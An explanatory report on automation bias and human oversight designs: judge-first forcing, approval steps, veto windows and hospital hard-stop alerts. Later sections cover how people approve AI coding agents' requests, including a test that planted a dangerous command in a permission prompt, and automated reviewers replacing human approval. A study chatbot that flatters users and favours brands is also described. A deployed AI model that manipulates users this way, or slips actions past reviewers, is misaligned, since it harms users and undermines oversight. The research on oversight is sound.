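| Waiting for advice | Looks at the case until the advice appears | The delay uses up part of the deadline |
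| Questioning the advice | States what it assumes or why it might be wrong | The extra work comes after the advice has arrived |

Judging first is supposed to counter anchoring, the tendency for the first piece of information people see to influence their later judgement. People can adjust away from an anchor, but this takes effort, and they may stop too soon when they are in a hurry. If they already have their own answer, a wrong suggestion visibly conflicts with it, which gives them a reason to look again. Hua and colleagues, and Rieger and Manzey in one of their experiments, also showed people advice only after a first look.

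With some aids, people can't judge first because the aid's alert is what prompts them to look. A doctor can read an X-ray before seeing the software's verdict, but a crew that looks at the screen because of a missile alarm already knows the computer's verdict.

### Choosing ingredients with a faulty aid

Buçinca and colleagues showed 199 online participants photographs of meals. For each meal, participants picked the ingredient with the most carbohydrate and a replacement with less carbohydrate but a similar flavour, each from a list of about ten. A simulated aid identified the right ingredient 75 percent of the time. When it was wrong, it missed that ingredient and suggested replacing another one.

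Some participants worked alone. Others saw the aid's suggestion and explanation at once, sometimes with a confidence figure. In the forcing designs, participants answered before seeing the advice, clicked a button to see it, or waited 30 seconds while a message told them that the AI was processing the image. Each participant used two designs. The results for picking the ingredient to replace were:

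| | No aid | Advice shown at once | Forcing designs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Picked the aid's wrong ingredient, when it was wrong | – | 64% | 48% |
| Picked the right ingredient, when the aid was wrong | 49% | 8% | 27% |
| Picked the right ingredient, all meals | 42% | 56% | 57% |

Forcing more than tripled the share of the aid's errors that people corrected. But they still did much worse on the meals where the aid was wrong than people who had no aid, and their accuracy over all meals hardly changed. The averages imply that when the aid was right, people picked the right ingredient about 72 percent of the time if they saw the advice at once and about 67 percent of the time with forcing, a loss that offset most of the gain on wrong advice.

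The benefit was smaller for the complete decision, which included choosing the replacement. When the aid was wrong, forcing reduced the share of people who followed its complete suggestion from 30 to 26 percent, but this difference was not statistically significant. Forcing raised the share who got both parts right from 3 to 9 percent, still below the 18 percent among people working alone.

The three forcing designs did not differ significantly from one another. Each person saw only three wrong suggestions per design, so the experiment could have missed a real difference. The experiment therefore supports forcing in general more strongly than it supports judging first in particular.

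Participants found the forcing designs more complex, and they caught the aid's errors best with the designs they liked and trusted least. Average ratings for trust and preference were slightly lower with forcing, but the differences were not statistically significant. Still, people who dislike a step have a reason to rush through it, which would defeat its purpose.

Buçinca and colleagues also measured need for cognition, how much a person enjoys effortful thinking, and split participants into a higher and a lower half. When the aid was wrong, forcing raised the share of complete decisions that were right from 2 to 11 percent in the higher half. The rise from 3 to 6 percent in the lower half was not significant. The halves differed less at the easier task of picking the right ingredient, where forcing added 21 percentage points in the higher half and 17 in the lower. The higher half also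 trusted and liked the forcing designs less than the ordinary ones, while the lower half rated them about the same.

### Explanations that make checking cheaper

Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues (2022), in *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making*, argue that people accept wrong advice when checking it takes more effort than it seems to be worth. On this account, forcing people to judge first makes them put in that effort, whereas a good explanation reduces the effort needed.

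Vasconcelos and colleagues found that people overrelied less on an aid when a right answer earned a bonus of 50 cents than when it earned one cent. Suppose the aid is wrong a fifth of the time, and checking always reveals and corrects the error. Checking then gains an average of 10 cents with the larger bonus and a fifth of a cent with the smaller one. For someone paid $4 for 20 minutes, the usual rate in these experiments, the larger gain is worth 30 seconds of effort and the smaller is worth less than one second.

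Participants had to decide which of four exits led out of a maze, with a simulated aid that was right 80 percent of the time. Some saw only the aid's answer. Others also saw its route highlighted on the maze, and when the aid was wrong, the route went through a wall. The highlighting made no clear difference in small and medium mazes. In the largest, a grid of 50 by 50 squares, it reduced overreliance, because following a marked route is much easier than solving a maze of that size.

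A written version of the route ("left, up, right") did not help. It gave people the same information, but they had to trace every step themselves. In a further test with 15 people, the route turned blue after it crossed a wall, and nobody accepted a wrong answer.

An experiment by de Jong and colleagues (2025) fits this account. They gave people only part of the aid's solution, to make them think through the rest. According to the summary in *AI Watchdog* (Poonsiriwong, Lertsutthiwong and colleagues, 2026), the partial solution reduced reliance on wrong answers compared with no explanation, but the complete solution worked better. Withholding part of the solution may have made people think more, but it also made the answer harder to check.

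A display that exposes an error at a glance seems ideal for someone in a hurry, but it is hard to build. In the maze experiments, Vasconcelos and colleagues designed the explanations so that every wrong answer came with a visible fault. But if software labels a jet as a missile because its criteria are too loose, it can accurately show that the jet met every criterion. That explanation would be easy to check, yet it would contain no error. The maze experiments also had no time limit, so the results don't show how quickly people could spot a subtler fault.

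### Judging first against a timer

*Accuracy-Time Tradeoffs in AI-Assisted Decision Making under Time Pressure* (Swaroop, Gajos and colleagues, 2024) is the most direct test of judge-first designs under time pressure. Online participants played doctors who prescribed medicines to sick aliens. For each alien, they saw a list of symptoms and a set of rules such as "migraine and thirst and bloating and low blood pressure → tranquillisers". They had to combine some rules, because one symptom could imply another, unlisted one. The best medicine scored 1, a correct but inferior one 0.5, and a wrong one 0.

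The aid recommended the best medicine 60 percent of the time, an inferior one 20 percent and a wrong one 20 percent, for an average score of 0.70. It also showed the implied symptom that led to each recommendation. Swaroop and colleagues counted overreliance whenever a participant gave the aid's answer and it was not the best one, so some answers counted as overreliance still earned half marks.

Some participants saw the advice with the case, some only after answering, and some never. A fourth group got a random mixture of the three. Under time pressure, one timer counted down the whole session and another counted down 60 seconds for each alien. The second timer turned orange with ten seconds left and red at zero, then counted into negative numbers. Participants could still answer after it reached zero.

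In Experiment 1 by Swaroop and colleagues, 159 people worked four five-minute shifts, alternating between having a timer and not having one. With timers, overreliance was 0.56 when people saw the advice first and 0.42 when they judged first. People took 39 seconds per case with advice first and 56 seconds when judging first. The difference in time was statistically significant, but Swaroop and colleagues do not report a significant difference in overreliance between these two groups.

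People who had worked with timers stayed fast after the timers disappeared, which made timed and untimed work harder to compare. This is useful to know because staff might also carry habits from a busy shift into a quiet one. To avoid the carryover in Experiment 2, the researchers assigned 316 new people to work either with or without timers for a single 20-minute session.

| | Average score | Seconds per case | Overreliance |
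|---|---|---|---|
| No aid, no timer | 0.66 | 86 | – |
| No aid, timer | 0.51 | 44 | – |
| Advice first, no timer | 0.77 | 76 | 0.41 |
| Advice first, timer | 0.74 | 41 | 0.59 |
| Judgement first, no timer | 0.79 | 79 | 0.36 |
| Judgement first, timer | 0.76 | 55 | 0.44 |

Time pressure significantly increased overreliance when people saw the advice first. With timers, people who judged first overrelied significantly less than those who saw the advice first, but they were slower and did not score significantly higher. Without timers, the two designs did not differ significantly in overreliance, speed or score. Judging first therefore made more difference to overreliance under time pressure, which is encouraging for its use in urgent work.

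People who judged first scored only 0.02 higher on average, even though they copied the aid less often when its answer was less than the best. The aid gave such answers in 40 percent of cases, and people who judged first copied them about 15 percentage points less often, which comes to six fewer copied answers per 100 cases overall. If they had given the best answer each time instead, their average score would have risen by about 0.045, because half of the replaced answers were wrong and half were inferior. They may have replaced some bad answers with other bad answers, or rejected the best medicine more often, and chance could account for the rest of the gap.

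Whether judging first is worth the extra 14 seconds depends on what else needs doing. At these speeds, someone who sees the advice first treats about 29 aliens in 20 minutes and scores about 22 points, while someone who judges first treats 22 and scores about 17. With a queue of patients, judging first would leave seven of them untreated to treat the others very slightly better. A crew with a single aircraft on its screen and a minute to decide has no queue, so it can use the extra 14 seconds if they fit within the minute.

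### What an enforced deadline would change

In Swaroop and colleagues' study, participants faced no direct penalty when the timer for a case ran out. Those who judged first also got more time. The timer reset to 20 seconds after their first answer so they could reconsider it, which gave them a recommended total of up to 80 seconds, compared with 60 for people who saw the advice first. Under a fixed limit, people would have to fit both steps into the same time.

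A participant working at the average judge-first pace would not finish within a 45-second cut-off. They would probably speed up, but their first answers would get worse. People without an aid scored 0.51 with the timer and 0.66 without it. Or they might spend so long on the first answer that they have no time left to use the advice. Someone who sees the advice first at least has an answer ready when time runs out, and it is usually reasonable.

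Swaroop and colleagues cite an earlier experiment by Cao and colleagues that separately shortened the two steps of a judge-first design. Giving people less time before their first answer did not consistently make them rely more on the advice, but giving them less time to reconsider usually made them rely on it less. A deadline that shortens the time to reconsider may therefore lead people to keep their first answer, right or wrong, which would reduce overreliance without giving them better control.

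A designer could limit the delay by showing the advice at a fixed time, whether or not the person had answered. The Patriot crew, for instance, could have seen the track alone for 15 seconds, then with the computer's label for the remaining 45. None of these experiments tested this design, and it would help only if the crew could learn something from the track in 15 seconds.

The alien puzzles also differ from urgent work in ways that could make forcing look either better or worse. Participants had everything they needed on the screen and could easily check the aid's explanation. In Experiment 2, the researchers excluded 75 of the 403 recruits because they failed the practice questions, so the remaining participants were fairly good at the task. On the other hand, new puzzles may make people think carefully anyway, as Swaroop and colleagues point out, which would leave less for forcing to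 add. Practised operators have more automatic habits for forcing to interrupt.

### Where forcing has failed

Forcing does not always work, even without a deadline. Vejandla and colleagues (2026) tested it on judgements of whether psychiatric patients might become violent. According to Poonsiriwong and colleagues, none of their three forcing designs reduced the bias that the AI's recommendations introduced among 373 participants. The failure was clearest in people with a low need for cognition.

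One possible reason is that thinking more doesn't give people more evidence. A participant looking at a photograph of a meal can find an ingredient that the aid missed. Someone judging a patient's risk of violence has no such quick check. If they share the aid's bias, their first judgement will repeat its error and appear to confirm it.

Poonsiriwong and colleagues also found no clear benefit from making people reply to a warning. Their 150 participants planned a trip and researched a work presentation with a chatbot that used manipulative tactics, such as flattering them or favouring a brand. A separate program warned some participants when it detected a tactic. People without warnings followed 71.7 percent of the manipulative recommendations, compared with 53.7 percent for those who received a simple warning at the time. Those who had to write a response to the warning followed 63.0 percent,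 which was not significantly different from either of the other groups. The experiment gives no reason to make hurried people write a response, though it doesn't establish that writing made the warning less effective.

The wording of a forcing question can also matter. Ghosh, Sarkar and colleagues (2026) had 214 people review the plans that AI writing tools display before or alongside a draft, and some of them first answered short questions about the plans. Questions about what a plan assumed reduced overreliance most, and did so without increasing mental effort. Participants thought that different questions, about what would happen if a key step changed, were more helpful, so, as with the meals, their opinions were a poor guide to which design protected them. Asking both sets of questions may not have helped and may even have done harm.

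The evidence is also mixed in medicine, where the idea began. Buçinca and colleagues cite studies in which forcing strategies used at the moment of decision improved diagnosis more than teaching doctors about bias did. But a controlled trial by Sherbino and colleagues (2014), listed in *If I Had All the Time in the World* (2023), found that forcing strategies did not reduce bias in diagnostic reasoning. *Who Does What?*, a paper on the roles people give to language models, adds that some studies found that forcing made automation bias worse, and mentions doctors' fatigue with repeated alerts.

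### When people commit too early

Judging first can also make people anchor on their own answer instead of the aid's, and they may defend it against better advice. Swaroop and colleagues raise this concern, citing a study of radiologists by Fogliato and colleagues (2022). Experts who have already put time and effort into a case may pay less attention to the aid's recommendation, and so benefit less when it is right. The radiologists spent about as long on the task whether the advice came before or after their own judgement. So the extra time that Swaroop and colleagues measured may not apply to experts, who have to read the image in either case.

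Time pressure makes early commitment more costly. Suppose an aid is right 90 percent of the time on a choice between two answers, and the person's mistakes are independent of the aid's. The person's first judgement is right 70 percent of the time when calm and 55 percent when hurried. In 100 cases, the disagreements would be:

| | Aid right, person wrong | Aid wrong, person right |
|---|---|---|
| Calm | 27 | 7 |
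| Hurried | 40.5 | 5.5 |

When the aid disagrees with their first answer, a calm person must be about four times as likely to keep a right answer as a wrong one to do better than someone who always follows the aid. A hurried person must be more than seven times as likely. These figures are invented, but the required ratio rises whenever first judgements get worse, because there are more chances to reject good advice and fewer to correct bad advice. If wrong advice could kill someone and rejecting right advice would only cause a delay, it may still be worth rejecting more right advice to catch some of the wrong advice.

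Miller raises a different objection in *Explainable AI is Dead, Long Live Explainable AI!* (2023). Cognitive forcing pushes people to consider other options, but the aid still explains only the one it chose, so someone who doubts its recommendation gets no information about the alternatives. This fits the meal experiment, in which many people avoided the aid's wrong suggestion but chose a different wrong answer.

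### Forcing only some cases or some people

Buçinca and colleagues propose using the strongest forcing only in the small share of cases where it is likely to improve the decision. The aid's own uncertainty could help select those cases. Suppose an aid makes 100 errors in 1,000 cases, and 76 of those errors fall in the 200 cases it is unsure about. If judging first adds 14 seconds per case, as it did in the timed puzzles, using it every time would add almost four hours. Using it only for the unsure cases would add about 47 minutes and still cover about three quarters of the errors.

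The other 24 errors would pass without a forced check, and an emergency that makes the aid's confidence figures unreliable could add many more. Selective forcing may also make people less careful when they aren't forced to judge first. Swaroop and colleagues found some evidence of this in a group that sometimes saw advice first and sometimes had to judge first. Without timers, this group overrelied on advice in the advice-first cases more than people who always saw advice first. With timers, the difference was not significant, perhaps because overreliance was already high.

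Designers could instead choose who has to judge first. Swaroop and colleagues split participants into two halves by how much they overrelied. On hard puzzles under time pressure, the half that overrelied more scored 70 percent when they judged first and 55 percent when advice came first. The other half did about as well either way, and were faster with advice first. The comparison is exploratory and uses only the timed mixed group, so each half probably had about two dozen people.

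These people are hard to identify in advance. Need for cognition seemed to matter in the meal experiment, but neither it nor any other personality trait significantly predicted overreliance in the alien puzzles. Past behaviour predicted it better, since people who overrelied in the first half of a session tended to do so in the second.

In real work, a system can measure someone's overreliance only from cases where the aid was wrong and somebody later established the right answer. If a person accepts five of the aid's ten wrong answers, their true rate of accepting wrong answers could plausibly be anywhere from about 20 to 80 percent. An air-defence crew may not see ten wrong labels in years of service, so its trainers would have to plant some in exercises.

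## Does an approval step keep control with the person?

Judge-first designs make people work on a case before they see the advice. With an approval step, the machine proposes an action first and carries it out only if a person consents. This prevents the machine from acting while nobody is paying attention, but it is much less reliable at stopping wrong actions. People approve most requests, and they check less when requests are frequent or time is short.

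### Approval and veto for the same action

Suppose software that helps run an electricity grid detects an overload and proposes cutting power to one district to prevent a wider blackout. The operator has 60 seconds to respond. With an approval step, the software cuts the power only if the operator consents. With a veto window, it cuts the power unless the operator objects in that time. Researchers call the first management by consent and the second management by exception.

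| What the operator does | Approval step | Veto window |
|---|---|---|
| Gives no answer, being busy or away | The district keeps its power, even if the grid needed the cut | The district loses power, even if the overload was a false reading |
| Agrees to a wrong proposal | The district loses power needlessly | The same |
| Rejects a right proposal | The blackout may spread | The same |

The two designs differ only when the operator doesn't answer in time. Let p be the share of proposals that are right, D the harm of leaving out a needed action and W the harm of taking a wrong one. If the operator gives no answer, the average harm is pD with an approval step and (1 − p)W with a veto window. The approval step is therefore safer if:

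(1 − p)W > pD

If 95 percent of proposals are right, an approval step is better than a veto window only when a wrong action is more than 19 times as harmful as a missed one. Wrongly cutting power to one district for an hour is probably less harmful than failing to prevent a regional blackout, so a veto window may suit the grid. The ratio can be much higher for an irreversible action, such as launching a missile. How often operators fail to answer affects how much the choice matters, but not which design is better.

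A veto window also makes it harder to tell afterwards whether anyone was in control. If the software cuts the power because the operator did not veto it, the log looks the same whether the operator checked the proposal and agreed or was out of the room.

### Why consenting takes less thought than deciding

Without a proposal, an operator has to find the overload, think of ways to relieve it and choose one, whereas they can approve a finished proposal if they simply see no reason to refuse it. A wrong proposal often looks reasonable because it follows logically from the software's mistake. To find that mistake, the operator has to redo some of the reasoning the proposal let them skip, but they can approve the proposal without doing so.

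People also have to predict what the machine will do once they consent. Olson and Sarter (2001), in *Management by consent in human-machine systems*, tested this with 30 Boeing 757 pilots. Each pilot flew eight descent scenarios while responding to clearances (instructions from air traffic control) and deciding whether to let the automated systems carry out their proposed actions.

Each scenario contained a different conflict. In some, the clearance had incompatible goals. For example, it might require the pilot to descend steeply and slow down at a rate the aircraft couldn't manage. In others, the automation carried out the clearance inappropriately, as it might by loading a new route and dropping a height limit that still applied.

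Pilots often failed to notice the conflicts, especially under time pressure, and so let the automation go ahead. They were particularly bad at noticing conflicts in how the automation carried out the clearance, and missed these most often when it did more than they expected. This makes sense because a pilot who checks only for the expected changes won't notice an extra one. Olson and Sarter attributed the failures to poor feedback from the systems and to pilots' difficulty predicting what the automation would do.

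Pilots might do even worse on ordinary flights. Every descent in the experiment included a conflict, which gave them good reason to become suspicious. A display listing every change the automation was about to make would help them with the unexpected ones, but they would need time to read it.

Cummings (2004) raised a similar concern about military command and air traffic control in *Automation Bias in Intelligent Time Critical Decision Support Systems*. Cummings argued that high levels of automation suit rigid tasks with little chance of failure and are unsuitable for urgent work in changing conditions, because no decision aid is perfectly reliable and a person can respond more flexibly to unexpected events. But time pressure can also make automation bias worse, so people may be least able to give proper consent in the situations where it matters most. Olson and Sarter's results fit this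 argument, since their pilots missed more conflicts when hurried.

### Prescribing alerts in hospitals

Hospitals have measured people's responses to repeated prompts better than almost any other workplace. When a doctor orders a drug by computer, the software may show an alert about an allergy, a dose or a dangerous combination of drugs. The doctor can usually override it.

This reverses the usual roles, because the doctor proposes the action and the computer flags a problem with it. A doctor who clicks through an alert without reading it is rejecting the aid's advice, which is underreliance if the alert was right. But the habit is much like approving a machine's proposal without reading it, since in both cases the person clicks to get on with the work.

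*Appropriateness of Overridden Alerts in Computerized Physician Order Entry* (Poly, Islam and colleagues, 2020) reviewed 23 studies in which clinicians overrode between 46.2 and 96.2 percent of alerts. *An Evaluation of Drug-Drug Interaction Alerts Produced by Clinical Decision Support Systems* (Alanazi, Alalawi and Aldosari, 2023) used later data from a Saudi hospital and found that doctors had overridden about 92 percent of 7,098 alerts about drug combinations. In one study from the 2020 review, clinicians overrode 94 percent of alerts about drug combinations in a hospital's emergency department and 57 percent on its general wards. Time pressure may explain some of this difference, but emergency patients also need different drugs.

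Doctors can override many alerts without being careless, because many alerts are irrelevant to the patient. Depending on the study, expert reviewers judged between 29.4 and 100 percent of overrides appropriate. *Are We Heeding the Warning Signs?* examined primary care alerts from software whose designers had already removed many unimportant ones. Clinicians still accepted only 40 percent of 24,849 alerts. Reviewers then examined 496 overrides by the 62 clinicians who overrode alerts most often, and judged 68.2 percent appropriate. The other 158 exposed patients to risks such as a sharp fall in blood pressure.

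An alert can therefore fail because it is useless and doctors correctly dismiss it, or because it is useful but doctors dismiss it since it looks like all the others. The override rate does not distinguish between these two failures.

### A stop that doctors could hardly avoid

One way to stop people clicking through alerts too easily is to make it nearly impossible. Strom and Schinnar (2011), in *Evaluating Health Information Technology's Clinical Effects*, describe a randomised trial that they and their colleagues published in 2010. The trial concerned warfarin, which prevents blood clots, and the antibiotic trimethoprim-sulfamethoxazole. Patients who take both are much more likely to bleed.

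The researchers randomly assigned 1,971 clinicians at two Philadelphia hospitals to two groups. In one group, a clinician who ordered either drug for a patient already taking the other saw a message that the software would not process the order. The clinician could get around the block by phoning the pharmacy or by stating on the screen that the patient needed the antibiotic to prevent a particular kind of pneumonia. Clinicians used the on-screen option for only seven alerts. In the other group, pharmacists continued to phone clinicians about the risk, as they had before the study.

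Strom's team counted a response as successful if the clinician did not order the drug again within ten minutes. This happened after 57 percent of the 194 alerts in the first group, compared with 13.5 percent of the 148 cases in the second group that would have triggered an alert. Strom and Schinnar describe the first group as 88 percent less likely to reorder, but this figure is the reduction in the adjusted odds. Clinicians in the first group repeated about 43 percent of orders, half the share in the second group, which was about 86 percent. The measure may also favour the alert, because a pharmacist's phone call could have changed a clinician's mind after the ten minutes.

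The alert also delayed treatment that four patients needed:

- One patient received the antibiotic three days late.
- A critically ill patient did not receive the antibiotic as a preventive treatment.
- Two patients received warfarin late, one by a day and the other by three days.

The researchers found no infection or clot caused by these delays, but the hospital's ethics board considered the delays serious enough to end the trial early. The board had been so sure the alert would work that it at first questioned whether it was ethical to deny it to half of the clinicians.

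The trial did not establish whether the alert did more good than harm. If the alert group had reordered as often as the other group, it would have placed about 85 more repeat orders, so about 21 repeat orders were avoided for each patient with a delay. The alert was therefore worthwhile if a delay was, on average, less than 21 times as harmful as a repeat order. But nobody had counted how many bleeds the avoided orders would have caused, and several of those orders could have been for the same patient, because the 194 alerts concerned only 52 patients.

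*Randomized clinical trial of a customized electronic alert requiring an affirmative response* (Strom, Schinnar and colleagues, 2010) tested a weaker form of confirmation. Before continuing, clinicians had to respond to an alert about prescribing warfarin with a common group of painkillers. This did not reduce joint prescribing any more than an ordinary passive alert did. Clinicians in the first trial had to make a phone call or give a specific medical reason, which is much harder to do without thinking.

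Powers, Shiffman and colleagues (2018) reviewed the wider evidence on hard stops in *Efficacy and unintended consequences of hard-stop alerts in electronic health record systems*. They defined a hard stop as an alert that either prevents an action or allows it only with a third party's permission. According to TechTarget, a trade news site, the reviewers saw an important role for hard stops but wanted more research on where to use them. Clinicians in one study accepted the stops well, probably because they rarely saw them. Powers and colleagues warned that designers who don't test hard stops with users are more likely to cause unintended harm.

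These findings suggest keeping hard stops for rare and serious errors, and giving people a quick way to override them when a patient can't wait. The Philadelphia alert allowed for urgent need, but for most patients this meant calling the pharmacy. Letting the doctor go ahead at once, with a pharmacist reviewing the order immediately afterwards, would reduce delays but catch fewer errors in time.

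### Repeated prompts and the time to read them

Habituation means that a person responds less to something that happens repeatedly without consequence. Someone who has approved 50 harmless requests has learned that approving is safe. If the next prompt looks the same, they may approve it before reading it.

Some of this skimming is a reasonable response to how rarely a check finds a dangerous request. If one request in 1,000 is dangerous and each check takes 20 seconds, a person spends on average more than five and a half hours on checks for each dangerous request they see. If one in 20 is dangerous, they spend less than seven minutes. People may have good reason to skim in the first case, even though a dangerous request is just as harmful as in the second.

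The Philadelphia trial suggests that even a hard stop may become less effective over time. The alert worked best in its first three months, and its effect then steadily declined, although the two groups still differed at the end. Clinicians could not just click past the alert, but they could learn that the pharmacy would usually help them proceed.

Some approval steps fail before habits form, because the organisation has too few reviewers. Suppose a system produces 120 requests an hour and a proper review takes five minutes. That is 600 minutes of work every hour, so the organisation needs ten reviewers working without breaks. A single reviewer would have 30 seconds per request.

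Ten is also too few in practice, because requests don't arrive at regular intervals. If they arrive at random, and review times vary widely around an average of five minutes, a standard queueing formula gives these results:

| Reviewers | Requests that have to wait | Average wait before review |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | Nearly all, eventually | Keeps growing |
| 12 | 45% | 67 seconds |
| 15 | 10% | 6 seconds |

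An emergency can easily double the number of requests, and then even 15 reviewers can't keep up. They have to let the queue grow or spend less time on each request. With an approval step, a growing queue delays necessary actions. With a veto window, the machine takes more actions that nobody has reviewed. Adding reviewers doesn't help if a review takes longer than the time available to act. The Patriot crew had one minute, so a five-minute review would have been useless however many people were available.

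### AI agents that ask permission

An AI agent is an AI system that can take actions, such as running programs or sending messages. Coding agents can request approval many times in a single session, so their developers have recently collected a lot of evidence on how people respond. Most of it comes from companies studying their own products, and they have a commercial interest in agents that interrupt people less.

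Anthropic's coding agent, Claude Code, originally asked users to approve each command or file change. Users accepted 93 percent of these requests, according to Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, which describes people paying less attention as they approve more. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) gives a later figure of 97 percent. About half of active command-line users had also written rules that let some commands run without approval.

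Users rejected 39 percent of the agent's plans, compared with 3 percent of its individual requests. Most of the commands were probably harmless, so the high approval rate for requests doesn't show that users were wrong. Plans come up less often, and a user can judge a plan against what they wanted without knowing what every command does. Rejecting a plan may also mean asking for a better one, so the difference doesn't measure how carefully people read.

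To measure how often people catch dangerous requests, Anthropic hired 1,053 professional testers through a research company. The testers worked on a coding task in a test environment, and partway through, the researchers replaced the text of one permission request with a clearly dangerous command. The testers knew they were being evaluated but not what for. Of the 1,053 testers, 143 (13.6 percent) rejected the command. An automated reviewer judging the same commands blocked 937 (89 percent).

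Testers caught about 17 percent of dangerous commands early in a session and about 5 percent after they had seen 50 or more requests. This drop is consistent with habituation. But each tester saw only one dangerous command, so the figures compare different people, and those who reached 50 requests may have been clicking faster from the start. People may also be more careful with their own files than in a test where they have nothing to lose.

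The testers would also have added little as a second check, according to the published counts. The automated reviewer blocked 937 of the 1,053 commands, and the testers caught only six of the 116 it missed. At their overall rate they would have caught about 16, so the commands that the software missed seem to have been harder for people too.

Anthropic responded in March 2026 by introducing an option called auto mode, which lets the automated reviewer decide on most requests (*Auto mode for Claude Code*, 2026). It made auto mode the default for individual and team subscribers in August. The agent now asks the user only in some cases, such as when the reviewer has blocked it three times in a row. Anthropic still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to live systems themselves.

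OpenAI made a similar change to its coding agent, Codex. Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues (2026), in *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight*, report that some users approved commands without fully understanding them, because they lacked expertise or were tired of reviewing. In their illustrative sample of 10,000 actions from OpenAI's own use, the agent took 9,280 within preset limits and needed no permission. Under the old system, a person would have had to decide on the other 720. An automated reviewer approved 713 of them and rejected seven, and only three of those seven ended with a question to the user.

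On these figures, people using the old system would have seen more than 100 requests for each one the automated reviewer rejected. The new system asks them about three actions instead of 720, which gives them far more time for each. But they no longer see the 713 the software approves, so they can't catch mistakes there. Trębacz and colleagues warn that automated review does not guarantee security.

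Some users change how they supervise an agent even when the defaults stay the same. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) reports that users with fewer than 50 sessions let the agent work without any approvals in about 20 percent of sessions, while those with 750 sessions did so in more than 40 percent. Experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9 percent of its turns compared with 5 percent for new users.

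Anthropic suggests that experienced users move from approving each step to watching the work and stepping in when necessary. This is close to a veto without a fixed time window, and it may be a better use of their attention. But the interruption rate is weak evidence that they catch dangerous actions, because users most often interrupted to supply technical information or corrections (32 percent of interruptions), and another 17 percent of interruptions happened because the agent was slow or doing too much.

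People using both companies' products have given up formal authority over individual actions, which they seldom used to stop anything. If the developers' tests are right, fewer dangerous commands now get through because a better check has replaced the person's. But people control the remaining errors no more effectively than before.

### What EU law requires

Article 14 of the EU's AI Act requires developers to design high-risk AI systems so that people can oversee them effectively (European Commission, *Article 14*, current text). Among other things, developers must enable the people in charge to understand the system's limits, stay aware of automation bias, override the system's output and stop it safely.

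Awareness of automation bias is a modest requirement, because Parasuraman and Manzey found that neither training nor instructions prevent it. The article doesn't set a minimum review time or a limit on how many of the system's errors people may accept. *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* (2025) notes that it is still hard to define when oversight is effective or when overseers understand a system well enough. A regulator could find that an organisation has trained its reviewer and provided a stop button, but still have no agreed test of whether 30 seconds per request is enough.

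The law is more specific about remote biometric identification, or recognising people at a distance, for example by their faces. An organisation may not act on such an identification until at least two people with the necessary competence, training and authority have separately verified it. EU or national lawmakers can waive this requirement for law enforcement, migration, border control or asylum if they consider it disproportionate. These exceptions cover some of the uses in which a false match could do the most harm.

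These rules do not apply yet. They were due to apply to most high-risk systems on 2 August 2026, according to White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act*, but an amending law postponed that date a few days beforehand. The European Commission's *Timeline for the Implementation of the EU AI Act* now gives 2 December 2027 for the uses listed in Annex III of the Act, including remote biometric identification. The date for high-risk AI built into products regulated by EU safety law is 2 August 2028.

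### Fewer prompts, graded by consequence

Reducing the number of requests is the most direct remedy for both habituation and lack of time. Suppose one reviewer receives 120 requests in an hour, six of them wrong. With 30 seconds for each, the reviewer catches 20 percent of the wrong ones, or about one. Now suppose software selects 12 requests for the reviewer to check for five minutes each, and the reviewer catches 80 percent of the wrong ones in that group. The reviewer then catches more wrong requests overall if the 12 include more than a quarter of all the wrong ones. A random 12 would include only a tenth on average, so a brief review of all 120 would catch more.

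The selection of requests for review therefore has to be good, but it is hardest to judge for the requests that nobody reviews. Organisations can test it by having people also review a small random sample of the requests that were not selected.

Selecting actions for review by their consequences avoids some of this difficulty, because people often know how harmful an action could be even when they can't tell how likely it is to be wrong. OpenAI's *Running Codex safely* describes this approach for coding agents, where low-risk actions run freely and higher-risk ones stop for review. On the electricity grid, the software could adjust voltages without asking, give the operator time to veto before it cut off a warehouse, and wait for approval before it cut off a hospital. But if the software has no record of a hospital in the district, it could cut off power there without waiting for approval.

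### A second reviewer, or a stated fact

A second reviewer can catch errors that the first one misses, but will also reject some right proposals. Take the earlier invented example of an aid that is right 90 percent of the time, with people who accept 80 percent of its wrong outputs and reject 5 percent of its right ones. If a second person with the same rates must also approve, and their mistakes are independent, the results in 1,000 cases are:

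| | One reviewer | Two reviewers |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong proposals accepted | 80 | 64 |
| Right proposals rejected | 45 | 88 |

The second reviewer prevents 16 wrong actions but blocks about 43 more right ones, so adding the reviewer is worthwhile only if a wrong action is more than about 2.7 times as harmful as a blocked right one. It also nearly doubles the staff needed.

Even this assumes that the two reviewers judge independently, which is hard to achieve. Two people looking at the same screen see the same errors, and the second may check less carefully after seeing that the first has approved. The AI Act's requirement that two people verify an identification "separately" therefore matters. A second reviewer who checks a different source, for example by phoning the substation, would add more than one who looks at the same overload reading.

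The last remedy is to make people state the fact on which the action depends before they can approve it. The grid operator might have to type the current load on the overloaded line. This helps only if the operator takes the figure from the evidence, because copying it from the proposal doesn't check it. The painkiller trial suggests that it is not enough to require a response of some kind. Ghosh and colleagues' questions about a plan's assumptions worked better, though not in an emergency.

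This step might take ten seconds, which fits within a 60-second window if the operator has only one request to handle. It works best when the person can read the fact from an instrument that the software doesn't control. The Patriot crew could have correctly stated that they had received no friendly reply from the Tornado, but they would still have needed to know that the aircraft's identification equipment might have failed.

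## Can control be shifted between person and machine as the pressure rises?

Approval steps and veto windows usually divide the work between person and machine the same way on a quiet day as in a crisis. Adjustable autonomy lets the machine's share of the work change during an operation. An air traffic controller might plan every descent alone when there are few aircraft, and get help from software when there are many. Experiments suggest that this can keep people's workload manageable, but few tested whether it helps people catch more of the machine's errors. Under the usual reasoning about when to shift control, the machine also gets more authority as time runs out.

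### Who changes the setting?

Researchers distinguish adaptable automation, in which the person changes the setting, from adaptive automation, in which the system does. *Adaptive Automation for Human-Robot Teaming in Future Command and Control Systems* describes several things that can trigger a change, each with its own weakness:

| Trigger | Example | Weakness when time is short |
|---|---|---|
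| The person's choice | A controller turns on a planning aid | Choosing takes attention from someone who is already busy |
| An event | An attack on an aircraft turns on all its defences | Designers must have foreseen the event |
| The person's performance | An operator misses changes on a map | Measuring performance takes from tens of seconds to many minutes |
| The person's body | Heart rate or pupil size suggests overload | The measures are fast but unproven in rough conditions |
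| A prediction | Planners expect a busy period | Everyone gets the same help, whether or not they need it |

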